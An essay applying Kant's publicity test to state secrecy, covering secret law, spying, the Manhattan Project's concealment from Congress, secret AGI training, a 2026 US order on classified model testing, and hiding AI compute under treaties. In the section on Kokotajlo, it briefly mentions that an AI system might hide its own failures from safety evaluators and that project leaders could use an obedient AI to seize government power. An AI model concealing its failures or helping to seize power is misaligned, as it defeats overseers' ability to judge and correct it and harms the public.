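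Pozen thinks deep secrets are especially likely to violate Kant's principle. Officials keep a secret deep because even a general description would ruin the plan, and a Kantian takes that as the sign of injustice. Officials also have little basis for believing the public would approve, because they would have to tell more people to find out, which would make the secret shallower. He doesn't think a vote could solve this, and compares authorizing deep secrets to voting away the right to vote.

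Mokrosinska objects on different grounds. A state that marks a file "classified" tells citizens not to look inside, and they can obey or disobey. If the state hides the file's existence, it hasn't given them that instruction. The restriction can't guide the people it is supposed to restrain, so in her view it has no authority over them.

Depth alone doesn't determine whether a secret is just. A surprise birthday party is a deep secret, and it wrongs nobody. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon points to shallow secrets that hide illegal government conduct, a problem she thinks scholars have neglected. The Polish prisons were still wrong after journalists began asking about them. Depth does affect the chance that anyone will discover the wrong, because freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits only work for people who already know roughly what to ask for.

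### Secret law

Secret law is harder for a Kantian to justify than a secret operation, because Kant defines public right as law that people must be able to know. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law gives examples from the Obama administration, which justified targeted killings with secret legal memoranda, including one that authorized killing an American citizen. The administration also kept confidential its criteria for putting someone on the target list, which were the general rule for these killings rather than an operational detail like the time of a strike.

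Philosophers of law mostly agree that secret laws are possible. Joseph Raz, whom Mokrosinska cites, says that a law can be secret as long as it isn't secret from everyone, because it can still guide the officials who apply it. This shows that a secret rule can work as law, but not that it is just to the person on the list, who isn't an official and may be killed under it.

MacIntosh (2018), in *Logically Private Laws*, goes further and argues that some laws *ought* to be secret. The laws he describes serve the public's interest but would stop doing good if people heard of them, because criminals would evade them and the public would probably become too uneasy to keep them. Kant would call such laws unjust. MacIntosh thinks they are justified when an arrangement would be best for everyone but some people are too ignorant or weak-willed to accept it. He also allows them in what he calls absolute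 war, where no arrangement suits both sides. His examples include an understanding among Canadian party leaders never to let a bill restoring the death penalty come forward, however angry voters are after a terrible crime.

Luban's repair partly supports MacIntosh. If only defensible objections count, and the public's objection comes from panic, then the fact that publicity would defeat the law doesn't show that the law is unjust. The weak point is that in MacIntosh's scheme the lawmakers decide whether the public is panicking, and because the law is secret they never hear the objection they have dismissed. Some Canadians favor the death penalty after careful thought rather than out of panic. MacIntosh suggests that elected representatives could oversee secret laws without telling the public, which would make the laws less deeply secret, but those representatives might share the lawmakers'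 low opinion of the voters.

*Secret Law* (2018), in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, proposes a middle course. Its principles for reform include keeping no secrets about the scope of secret law and governing secret law by public rules. Citizens could then know which subjects secret rules cover and who may write them. The government could still hide a technical rule about how agents handle an informant, but it would have trouble hiding that it had given itself permission to torture.

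### Assessing a secret afterwards

Publishing the rule in advance doesn't help someone find out whether officials broke it in her case. Santoro and Kumar (2024), in *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment*, argue that a person who has a right is also entitled to any available knowledge of circumstances that might prevent her from enjoying it. They accept that governments will keep some secrets, but say that a secret interference with a right is legitimate only if the person can assess the circumstances afterwards. They also say the government owes her a justification.

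Suppose an intelligence service reads a journalist's messages for six months because it wrongly suspects her of working for a foreign state. It can't warn her in advance without ruining the investigation. Under a right of assessment, it would later have to tell her what it did and why, and she could contest its reasons. This would also improve the service's reasoning beforehand, because an officer who knows he will have to explain himself to the journalist is less likely to simply assume that the public would agree with him.

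If the journalist doesn't know that anyone read her messages, she can't ask for an explanation, so the service must have a duty to notify her. Assessment afterwards also comes too late for irreversible harms. And a favorable verdict then doesn't make the original maxim just, because Kant's test concerns justification, which gives reasons in advance. Mokrosinska uses the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justification and vindication, in which people are glad that someone acted although the action was wrong.

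### What Kant says about spies

Governments often defend secrecy as protection against foreign spies, and Kant disapproved of spying. His sixth preliminary article forbids states at war from committing hostile acts that would make trust impossible in a later peace. Kant's *On Perpetual Peace* (trans. Ian Johnston, 2012) lists assassination, poisoning, breaking the terms of a surrender and inciting treason. He uses spying to show how such practices spread. Spies exploit other people's dishonesty, and states that get used to employing them in war keep doing so in peacetime. He counts the sixth article among the strict ones, which states must obey at once whatever the circumstances.

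This helps a state that keeps secrets to stop spies. If spying is wrong, a foreign intelligence service has no defensible ground for objecting to secrecy that frustrates it, and we cannot judge from its opposition whether the secrecy is unjust.

The argument that lets a state guard its codes doesn't let it hide its own spies. "We hide our methods so that we can go on bribing officials in your ministries" is a maxim that protects spying, which Kant condemns. Much of what governments call protecting sources and methods is secrecy of this sort. A consistent Kantian would be much less sympathetic to it, even when a state is hiding the identity of a traitor it has recruited abroad and exposing him might get him killed.

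Kant objects to spying because of the need for trust, and the publicity test might not have led him to the same objection. Everyone knows that states spy on one another, yet they still succeed at it. Kant's objection doesn't contradict the test, because passing it doesn't show that a maxim is just. For the same reason, a state can't show that its espionage is just by pointing out that everybody knows about it.

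Foreigners may want information for reasons other than theft. A neighboring state, for example, may ask whether a dangerous machine exists because it is worried about its own safety. Kant condemns spying as a way to get the answer, but his remarks about spies leave open whether the neighbor has a right to ask.

### Five AI secrets

Model weights are the easiest AI secret to justify. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that the files can run to terabytes but are trivial to copy for someone with unrestricted access. It describes a five-level security scheme by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. The lowest level keeps out amateur hackers, and the highest is meant to withstand the most capable state espionage organizations, which have a thousand or more people and can spend years recruiting insiders, tampering with hardware and measuring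 a building's electromagnetic emissions. RAND published this scheme, and a spy who has read it must still get past the defenses.

The table applies the test to weights and four other secrets. Each maxim names an end, a means and the people whose rights are at stake.

| Secret | Maxim | Who would oppose it if published | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | "We let only vetted and monitored staff handle the weights, so that nobody can steal the model and use it against others." | Thieves and rival states, without good grounds; some staff and advocates of open models, with arguable ones | Passes if staff know the rules they work under |
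| Data center defenses | "We hide layouts, guard routines and alarms from outsiders, so that intruders can't plan around them." | Intruders and saboteurs | Passes |
| Dangerous test results: the recipe | "We withhold the weapon instructions our model produced, but warn those who can protect the public." | People who want the weapon | Passes |
| Dangerous test results: the danger | "We hide from users and the public that our model is dangerous, so that we can keep selling it." | Users, regulators and anyone the model might harm, with good grounds | Fails |
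| Existence of a system | "We hide from citizens and other states that we have a system that could endanger them, so that nobody can interfere with it." | Citizens, legislators and threatened states, with good grounds; aggressors, without them | Fails as a permanent rule; a short delay under a published rule may pass |
| Purpose of a program | "We make citizens pay for an AI program and hide what it is for, so that they won't object." | Taxpayers, staff and the people the program will be used on, with good grounds | Fails |

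Naming the people affected matters even when the secret is a model's weights, because the measures that protect the weights can fall mainly on employees. AI Frontiers describes polygraph tests, continual monitoring and, for some employees, work in sealed buildings where they can't bring a phone. It also notes that background checks could be impossible to complete for many candidates, since by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. An engineer who accepts monitoring when she takes the job has little to complain about, but she has a defensible objection if the laboratory secretly ranks its staff by country of birth. The maxim must then include the ranking as well as the aim of protecting the weights.

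The secrecy also has to be necessary. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that most work in a laboratory doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. He also said that nobody had a reliable way to stop outsiders from extracting information about a model once it was online. A company that sells access to its model therefore can't justify isolating its whole staff by saying that the model might otherwise leak.

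Keeping a data center's defenses secret passes the test easily, as long as the secret is only about defenses. People who live nearby have an interest in the data center's fire risks and water use, and an owner who keeps that information secret by calling it "site security" is acting on a different maxim.

Dangerous test results need two rows because they can contain two secrets. If testers find that a model can guide a beginner through making a toxin, one secret is the steps and the other is that the model can provide them. The steps are dangerous to publish, and hardly anyone has a right to them. But users and bystanders could use the knowledge that the model has this ability to protect themselves or demand a fix. A laboratory might reasonably wait a few weeks to announce the ability while it repairs the model, if it tells a regulator immediately and a published rule limits the delay, so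 that it can't stay silent for as long as the model makes money.

Officials would word the maxim about a system's existence more favorably, saying that they are hiding the system so that an enemy can't prepare against it. For some weapons that is a fair description, but it leaves out the citizens, who also aren't told and may also be at risk. A government could publish the kinds of military AI it is prepared to build and the limits on their use, tell a legislative committee about each system, and give the Glomar reply when anyone asks about a particular one. That policy would probably pass the test. But the reply gives no protection if nobody outside the project has reason to suspect that such a system is possible, because nobody will ask.

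A program's purpose is the hardest secret to reconcile with Kant, because the purpose is part of the maxim. A rule such as "we may conceal what some programs are for" omits the purpose, so publishing it gives citizens nothing to judge. A government can state the purpose in general terms and keep the details secret, for instance by saying that a program looks for flaws in the army's own software without listing the flaws. But if the program also reads citizens' private messages, the government has not accurately described what the program is for.

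## Classified AI programs and the citizens they are hidden from

Officials may classify an AI program to prevent thieves from copying it or to prevent their own legislature from ending it. The same secrecy serves both aims, and officials who have both usually mention only the risk of theft.

### Two maxims for one program

Suppose an army is building an AI system to plan its operations. The officials in charge might be acting on the maxim "we hide our methods from outsiders, so that thieves and hostile states can't copy the system", or on the maxim "we hide the program from the legislature, so that it can't stop us".

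Publishing the maxim about thieves does the program little harm, just as an army loses nothing by admitting that it hides its ammunition depots. Legislators can still ask what the system is for, what it costs and what limits apply to it, because officials can answer without explaining how it works. But the maxim can fail Kant's test if officials stretch "methods" to cover something citizens could reasonably object to, such as training the system on their medical records.

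The maxim about the legislature fails at the third of Kant's four steps. Its end is to keep the program going, its means is to keep legislators ignorant, and it affects both them and the citizens they represent. Announcing the maxim would defeat the plan, because legislators could refuse any money that officials won't account for, question the minister under oath, or make this kind of concealment a crime. They could do so even if officials didn't say which program they were hiding, as an agency does when it gives the Glomar reply.

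The fourth step is to ask whether the legislators would have good grounds for defeating the program. Kant thinks they would. In *Perpetual Peace* he says every state should be a republic, meaning that its executive is separate from its legislature, and he calls a government despotic if it carries out laws it has made itself. Officials who hide a program so that the legislature can't stop it have taken over a decision that isn't theirs. A legislator can object to this even if she would have voted for the program.

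If a proper decision binds citizens who disagree with it, as Mokrosinska argues, it also binds officials, even those who sincerely expect the legislature to make a terrible mistake. The legislature may choose to know less, for example by passing a law that lets a small committee review secret programs on its behalf. Officials who follow such a law aren't hiding anything from the legislature to escape its control.

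Most real programs probably involve some of each motive. One clue is what officials withhold, since officials who only want to protect their methods have no reason to keep a legislator from learning facts that a thief couldn't use. Another is whether they keep the secret after learning that a rival already has the methods. Neither clue is conclusive, because an enemy can estimate a project's size even from its total cost, and officials often don't know what a rival has.

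### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, shows how hard it is to separate the motives for secrecy. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* lists the official reasons: to keep Germany and Japan ignorant, avoid prompting Germany to speed up its own work, prevent spying and sabotage, and use the bomb with maximum surprise. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, let people know only what they needed for their jobs, and he applied this rule to members of Congress too.

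At first the Manhattan Project used money that Congress had already given the Army. By early 1944 it needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and President Roosevelt had congressional leaders briefed. On February 18, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the science administrator Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall told three House leaders about the project's cost, the science and the bomb's likely power. Four senators heard much the same in June. All seven promised their support and agreed to keep the purpose of the money out of public discussion.

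The money for the Manhattan Project went into the military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson says she searched the record of the floor debates and found no real discussion of the bill's contents. In a 1965 interview, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves said congressional leaders told the other members that it was all right and not to ask questions.

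Some members of Congress asked about the project anyway. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) told Stimson that February how he had answered a House subcommittee in closed session. He had said that the project was extremely secret, that the President had ordered it, that it was important to winning the war, and that it had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions. Two weeks later he met three congressmen and told them that he didn't know the nature of the project himself.

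One of the three was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who liked to investigate waste at military sites. Engel said it was his duty to ask what the War Department was spending public money on, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of land, housing and road costs, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Stimson and another congressman then persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor, in return for a promised visit to some of the project's sites.

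The project's leaders may also have feared that Congress would stop them, but the evidence for this is less clear. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says they hid the project from Congress partly because they thought it would cut off their money. The official account doesn't directly confirm this, but the National Counterintelligence Center reports that they expected trouble once they needed new funds, and that Stimson and Groves toured the Tennessee plant in April 1945 to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen". The leaders may have worried about leaks, money or both.

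Patterson's cost breakdown is better evidence. If the price of roads was too sensitive to show Congressman Engel, it was still too sensitive after he got angry. Patterson could reply that an angry speech on the House floor would have revealed more than the breakdown did. Even so, he was deciding what to disclose based on what would quiet Engel, as well as on whether the information would help Germany.

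The Soviet Union, meanwhile, was learning about the project from spies. In October 1942, a Communist Party leader on the West Coast advised a party member at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory to keep his job so he could learn about the secret work there. The employee and others passed information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. American counterintelligence knew by February 1943 that the Soviets were getting data from the laboratory, a year before anyone briefed the Speaker of the House. By April 1944, a Soviet agent had obtained technical information from the Chicago laboratory. The most useful material came from Los Alamos in late 1944 and early 1945, and the project's agents didn't discover that leak until after the war.

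Before he became president, Harry Truman knew less about the Manhattan Project than the Soviet vice consul did. When he was a senator, the committee he led on war spending decided to visit the plutonium works in Washington State, but the War Department refused to let it in. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018) notes that officials had briefed Vice President Henry Wallace in 1941, but Truman, who succeeded him, still needed a briefing in 1945. Groves believed that Truman knew nothing about the project until he became president.

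This comparison shows that keeping Congress ignorant didn't protect the bomb from the Soviet Union, because the Soviet spies worked in the laboratories. That doesn't mean the secrecy was useless. Germany was the enemy the project's leaders feared most, and they found no evidence of German spying on the project. If they had told all of Congress, Germany might well have found out.

The method of funding also outlasted the war. Edmondson cites the reporter Tim Weiner's view that the 1944 line item was the first "black budget", and that this practice of hiding secret programs under harmless headings grew enormously during the Cold War. The historian Garry Wills goes further, treating the project's secret work and funding as the model for later covert government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bomb Power* (2010), a review of Wills's book, reasonably criticizes him for sometimes calling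 the bomb a precedent for later presidential power and sometimes its cause. The weaker claim, that the bomb was a precedent, is enough to worry a Kantian, because officials can easily reuse an arrangement that most legislators accepted only for a world war.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

In April 2025, Kokotajlo applied the Manhattan Project's example to AI in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance someone would build it before 2030, and expected its existence to be a closely guarded secret for some months. He guessed that companies at the time typically announced a new ability three to nine months after developing it, and that the leaders of an AGI project would try to wait longer while using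 the system to build stronger ones.

Kokotajlo expects the leaders to keep their programs secret because they fear a public backlash, general chaos, and competitors racing harder to catch up. Privately, they may also fear being shut down or slowed down. A project can publish its maxim fairly safely if it is hiding only from competitors, but not if it is hiding from people with the authority to shut it down.

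Kokotajlo worries most that too few people will be able to judge whether the AI is safe. Only a few dozen would be responsible for finding out whether it was aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. An even smaller group of company leaders and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. He recalls that some Manhattan Project physicists feared the first test might ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. He expects similar arguments inside an AGI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. Some AI failures would also be hard to catch because the system might try to hide them.

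The Manhattan Project partly supports him. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier if secrecy rules hadn't kept researchers from putting two facts together. Groves thought the same rules made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Szilard's estimate is hard to check, and he disliked the rules from the start. But James Franck, a physicist who conceded that the Army had to be strict, also said that secrecy had wasted talent and time.

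Kokotajlo also worries that if the AI is aligned and obeys the people in charge, they could use it to take over the government. They might start with something smaller, such as asking the AI how to avoid a trial they feared they would face for taking reckless risks if they gave up control. He doesn't think telling the president would prevent this. A president who had already joined the project would be inclined to treat a whistleblower as a traitor, so a cynical project leader would have good reason to bring the president in early.

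Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad because it would set off a race, and the winner might be whoever cut the most corners on safety. He changed his mind partly because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out even if the American public didn't. He had also hoped that power would be safe if good people built AGI first, but now thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse it. And he had thought the only options were secrecy and releasing everything. He now wants the public to know what the systems can do and scientists to have access to study them, without giving terrorists the model weights.

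His proposals are fairly specific, though he says he is less confident in them than in the argument behind them:

- Company leaders would say publicly that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it.
- Once a company's models reached certain test scores, it would publish the best results of its internal systems.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
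- The company would publish a safety case, which is a documented argument that its systems aren't endangering people, and its employees could criticize it in public without asking permission.

Kant's test supports some of these proposals more than others. Citizens can't judge a plan to build AGI unless they know that the plan exists, roughly what the system can do, and why its makers think it is safe, so they have a strong claim to the test results and the safety case. Giving access to ten thousand researchers may be wise, since far more people would look for faults, but a smaller number could be enough to make the maxim public. Such wide access also carries more risk of theft and misuse. Kokotajlo accepts that disclosure has downsides, and thinks that project leaders will exaggerate them.

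One reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* replied that disclosure wouldn't spread power. Whoever sets the AI's goals will have the power, the reader argued, so telling the president only moves it from the company to the president. If the company told the public instead, the government would take over, or the public would decide through some badly broken procedure. This is a good objection to the hope that publicity alone will make AGI democratic, but it is weaker against disclosure before the system exists, when a legislature could still forbid the project or set conditions.

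Kokotajlo also expects AI to make secret projects easier to staff by doing much of the research. The Manhattan Project employed about 120,000 people when Patterson wrote his memorandum. Members of Congress heard about it from their constituents, and Engel knew enough to ask about it. An AI project with a few hundred people in an office building would attract much less attention.

### The June 2026 order

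On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up government testing of advanced AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can perform tasks such as breaking into computers, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

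Companies can choose whether to take part. Those that do can ask whether their model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a compulsory license. The agencies had until August 1, 2026, to set up the testing process and design the framework for companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order doesn't require them to publish the framework or report to Congress.

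Much of this can pass Kant's test. The public knows that the testing exists, what it is meant to measure, who is in charge and that the process is secret. The order gives no reason for classifying the tests, but a plausible maxim is one that few people could reasonably object to: "we hide our tests so that companies can't train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers can't learn which weaknesses we look for".

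The order classifies the process for setting the threshold but doesn't make clear whether the threshold itself must stay secret. While participation is voluntary, a secret threshold does companies little harm, because they break no law by crossing it. If the government later made testing compulsory and kept the threshold secret, Kant's objection to secret law would apply directly, because a company might be unable to tell when the law required it to test.

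People outside the arrangement also have a stake in it. A hospital running old software would want to know that a new model could break into its systems. Trump ordered agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The hospital may therefore get protection even if nobody tells it which model is dangerous. That addresses its most urgent complaint, but it doesn't help citizens decide whether a company should be releasing such a model in the first place.

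The NSA, which takes part in the testing, breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and early access to a powerful model could help with both. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models and does not mention attacks. But if officials planned to use their early access for attacks, "testing" would no longer be an honest description of the program. Congress would have reason to ask about this, but the order gives it no regular occasion to do so.

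The order also deals with companies' models, so it reveals little about AI that the government builds for itself. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, had a classified annex. The public text disclosed that the annex existed and that it covered sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. This makes the annex a shallow secret, because a legislator who reads the memorandum knows to ask for it. But the word "including" suggests that the annex covers other matters too, and she can't tell from the public text what they are.

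### Briefing a few people in confidence

Governments often answer complaints about secret programs by saying that they have told a few senior legislators. There is a real case for keeping the number small. Suppose each person briefed has the same chance, *p*, of leaking the secret, and that they act independently. If officials brief *n* people, the chance that nobody leaks is:

P(no leak) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

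If each person briefed independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, a group of seven has about a 93% chance of keeping it. The whole Congress of 1944, with 531 seats, would have about a 0.5% chance. Officials may therefore refuse to brief everyone without trying to evade democratic control. But at the same invented leak rate, a committee of twenty would have about an 82% chance of keeping the secret, so the risk of a leak doesn't justify briefing only a handful of leaders unless a leak would be disastrous.

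The legislators must also be able to act on what they learn. The seven leaders in 1944 could have refused the money, but they were badly placed to judge the project. Edmondson found that one senator learned of his meeting by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Senator Elmer Thomas later wrote that he had never heard the word "fission" before. He had no expert of his own to consult, and the people explaining the bomb to him were also asking for the money. Legislators briefed in the same way on an unreleased AI model would have to take its developers' word that the safety tests were good.

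Confidential inspection can have the same weakness. In May 1945, five congressmen, including Engel, spent two days at the Tennessee plant, guided by Groves and the district engineer. They came back convinced that the government had spent the money well. They may have been right, but the men they were inspecting had chosen what to show them. Patterson had earlier suggested sending legislators of "outstanding discretion and reliability", qualities that suit someone who must keep a secret. An inspector also needs to be stubborn, and stubbornness was largely what got Engel his visit.

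The leaders also helped hide the project from their colleagues by agreeing to discourage questions. The maxim was roughly "we tell a few trusted leaders, and they keep the other members from asking questions, so that the funding passes". Most members would probably have tolerated this during the war, since they accepted their leaders' assurances without protest. They would have good reason to object to it as a permanent rule, because they would be voting on spending bills that their own leaders had helped disguise.

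Congress later created a regular committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, to oversee nuclear work. This was a clear improvement, because everyone knew that the committee existed and whom to hold responsible, but the public still couldn't judge the largest decisions. Restricted Data's *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (2021) describes a 1949 broadcast debate about whether the atomic program was too secret, in which Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the committee, let slip that the United States was working on a far more powerful bomb. Until then, officials and a few legislators had been discussing in secret whether to build it, so citizens couldn't tell their representatives in the discussion what they thought.

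Confidential briefings are therefore a poor substitute for publishing a program's purpose, but they work better as a check on details the government has good reason to hide. A legislature could announce that it will fund secret AI programs only for listed purposes. It could also announce that a committee chosen by its members will review each program with its own technical staff and can cut off funding. The committee would also need to be able to tell the full legislature when officials refused to answer its questions, even if it couldn't repeat them.

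That last power is less dangerous than it sounds. In 2020, Senator Mike Lee walked out of a briefing on the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and complained on television about how little officials had told him. By Edmondson's account, he described the questions and answers without giving away classified information. The senators briefed in 1944 had promised absolute silence, so they couldn't even have said they were dissatisfied.

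## Hidden computing capacity and secret terms between states

Suppose a government fills a large data center with AI chips and tells nobody how many it has. If no agreement limits its computing capacity, it has broken no promise, and other states have at most a reason to worry. But if it has signed a treaty that caps everyone's capacity, the same secrecy wrongs the other signatories, who gave something up because they trusted it to comply.

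### What a promise changes

Without an agreement, the government's maxim might be "we don't tell rivals how much computing capacity we have, so that they can't plan around it". The government can safely publish this maxim, because rivals would learn only that they have to guess, which they already knew. They may respond by building more capacity, but the government never promised to tell them how much it has.

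Kant's warning about war chests covers stockpiling computing capacity, but it comes in the third preliminary article, which he allows states to put into effect gradually, as circumstances permit. He allows no such delay for the first article, which forbids peace treaties with secret reservations.

A state can also do wrong by lying, even if it breaks no treaty. The maxim "We publish a low figure for our computing capacity so that rivals feel safe and build less" would fail the test, because rivals who knew it would ignore the figure. They would also have good reason to complain, because the state is trying to control their decisions by deceiving them.

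### Reservations and broken promises

Under Kant's first preliminary article, a peace treaty is invalid if the parties secretly reserve some matter for a future war. He imagines states that are too exhausted to go on fighting and do not mention their old claims, but intend to revive them at the first good opportunity. He says they have signed only a truce, because a real peace cancels every existing cause of war, even those a skilled researcher could still find in the archives.

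Two rival states worn out by the cost of competing might likewise accept a cap on AI chips while each planned to abandon it as soon as it had a better chip design. An inspector would find nothing wrong, because neither state would be hiding any chips, but they would have agreed only to a pause.

Kant also describes a subtler trick, in which statesmen word a treaty so that they can later interpret it to their advantage. An AI treaty would leave room for this because it would have to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the United States had to revise the definition in its export rules, and that future advances could let other kinds of hardware do the same work. A state that signs while privately planning to classify half its chips as something else is making a secret reservation, even if it hides none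 of the chips.

Kant also considers a case in which one state has promised another aid, money or territory, and the first state's survival now depends on getting out of the promise. Its ruler argues that he is two persons. He made the promise as sovereign, who answers to nobody, but he is also the state's highest official, who must answer to the state and may therefore release it from the promise. Kant replies that if the ruler published this maxim, other states would avoid him or unite to resist him, so the maxim must be unjust.

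His prediction isn't entirely right. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets any member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. That is close to the ruler's excuse, yet nearly every state has joined. But all members have the same right, and a member that uses it must give three months' notice, so the others have time to respond. An AI treaty could include a similar clause. A state that feared for its survival could then leave openly, but it would have no excuse for staying in the treaty while ignoring its terms.

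### Signing a limit and keeping a reserve

Suppose a state acts on the maxim "we sign a limit on computing capacity and hide what we hold above it, so that the others are held back and we aren't". If it announced this before the signing, without saying where the chips are, the other states would refuse to sign or would keep reserves of their own. Either way the plan would fail, because it depends on their restraint. Their objection would also be defensible, since they were giving up capacity in return for the same sacrifice from this state.

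The maxim of keeping a hidden reserve of computing capacity fails the publicity test more clearly than annexation does in Kant's example. The strongest power on a continent has little to fear from a policy of annexing small states, but it loses as much as anyone when another signatory cheats. Even a state that planned to cheat would object to cheating by the others. Novak reports that some scholars treat the publicity principle as a variant of the categorical imperative, and this maxim fails both tests. If every signatory kept a hidden reserve, the limit would restrain nobody and no state would gain the lead its reserve was meant to secure.

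A more sympathetic government might justify a small hidden reserve of computing capacity as insurance, to be used only if other states cheat. Its fear could be reasonable, but the other states can't tell this reserve from one meant for winning a decisive advantage, and they would all want the same insurance.

The government could ask for that insurance in the negotiations. The treaty might let each party keep 5,000 spare chips, switched off and monitored by inspectors. The government may worry that an enemy would attack a declared reserve first. Every other party shares this serious concern, so they could discuss how to protect the reserves. If the government still prefers a hidden reserve when it could have a protected one, it probably wants more than insurance.

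### How much capacity a state could hide

Researchers usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.

The best public estimate of hidden computing capacity comes from comparing the number of chips produced with the number whose owners are known. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from a world total of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, had traced 15.7 million of them, or about 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.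 They take this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The number of physical chips may be quite different, since some newer chips each have the computing power of several H100s.

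A bound of a million isn't very reassuring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the most powerful AI data center of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, while the leading data centers of mid-2024 had 100,000. A hidden cluster within that bound could be about 70% as powerful as Colossus 2.

It also depends on ownership records that are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China, and it tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them. A company's chip purchases can be well known even if nobody outside it knows where it has installed them.

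A large cluster is harder to hide because it uses so much electricity. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so 100,000 would need about 120, roughly as much as 110,000 American homes. Other estimates are similar. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s implies 100 megawatts for 100,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts a single H100 at 700 watts, and Epoch AI says a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so 100,000 H100s would need about 140 megawatts.

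The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten judge the chance of finding a site whose owner makes no effort to hide it.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | High |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Fairly high, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Much lower, because it resembles ordinary commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Very low, because it has no distinctive outward features |

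Koopmanschap and Barten say that if owners try to hide their sites, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

The 10,000 figure is also less certain than it looks, because it rests on a single public analysis. That analysis used a computer program to search satellite images, and the program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller data centers than the program did.

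A large data center may contain no AI chips, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone has cheated. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. The public record is also incomplete, so a gap in it doesn't show that someone is hiding something. Epoch AI estimates in its *Methodology* that its database of data centers covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in data centers that Epoch AI hasn't catalogued yet, since it gives priority to the largest and most of its entries are in the United States.

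Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centers. Fewer than twenty factories make the chips. Over 80% of the electricity that data centers use goes to work other than AI, so searching every large one would needlessly intrude on many owners. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that even classified government programs have probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

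Tracking works best for chips made after an agreement begins. For older chips, inspectors depend on honest declarations and on whatever they can detect, which is a problem for strict agreements. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring any cluster above 16 H100s, a threshold hundreds of times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can reliably find.

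The problem also grows over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the computing power needed falls to about a third each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A treaty meant to prevent a particular danger would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power, toward the amounts hardest to detect.

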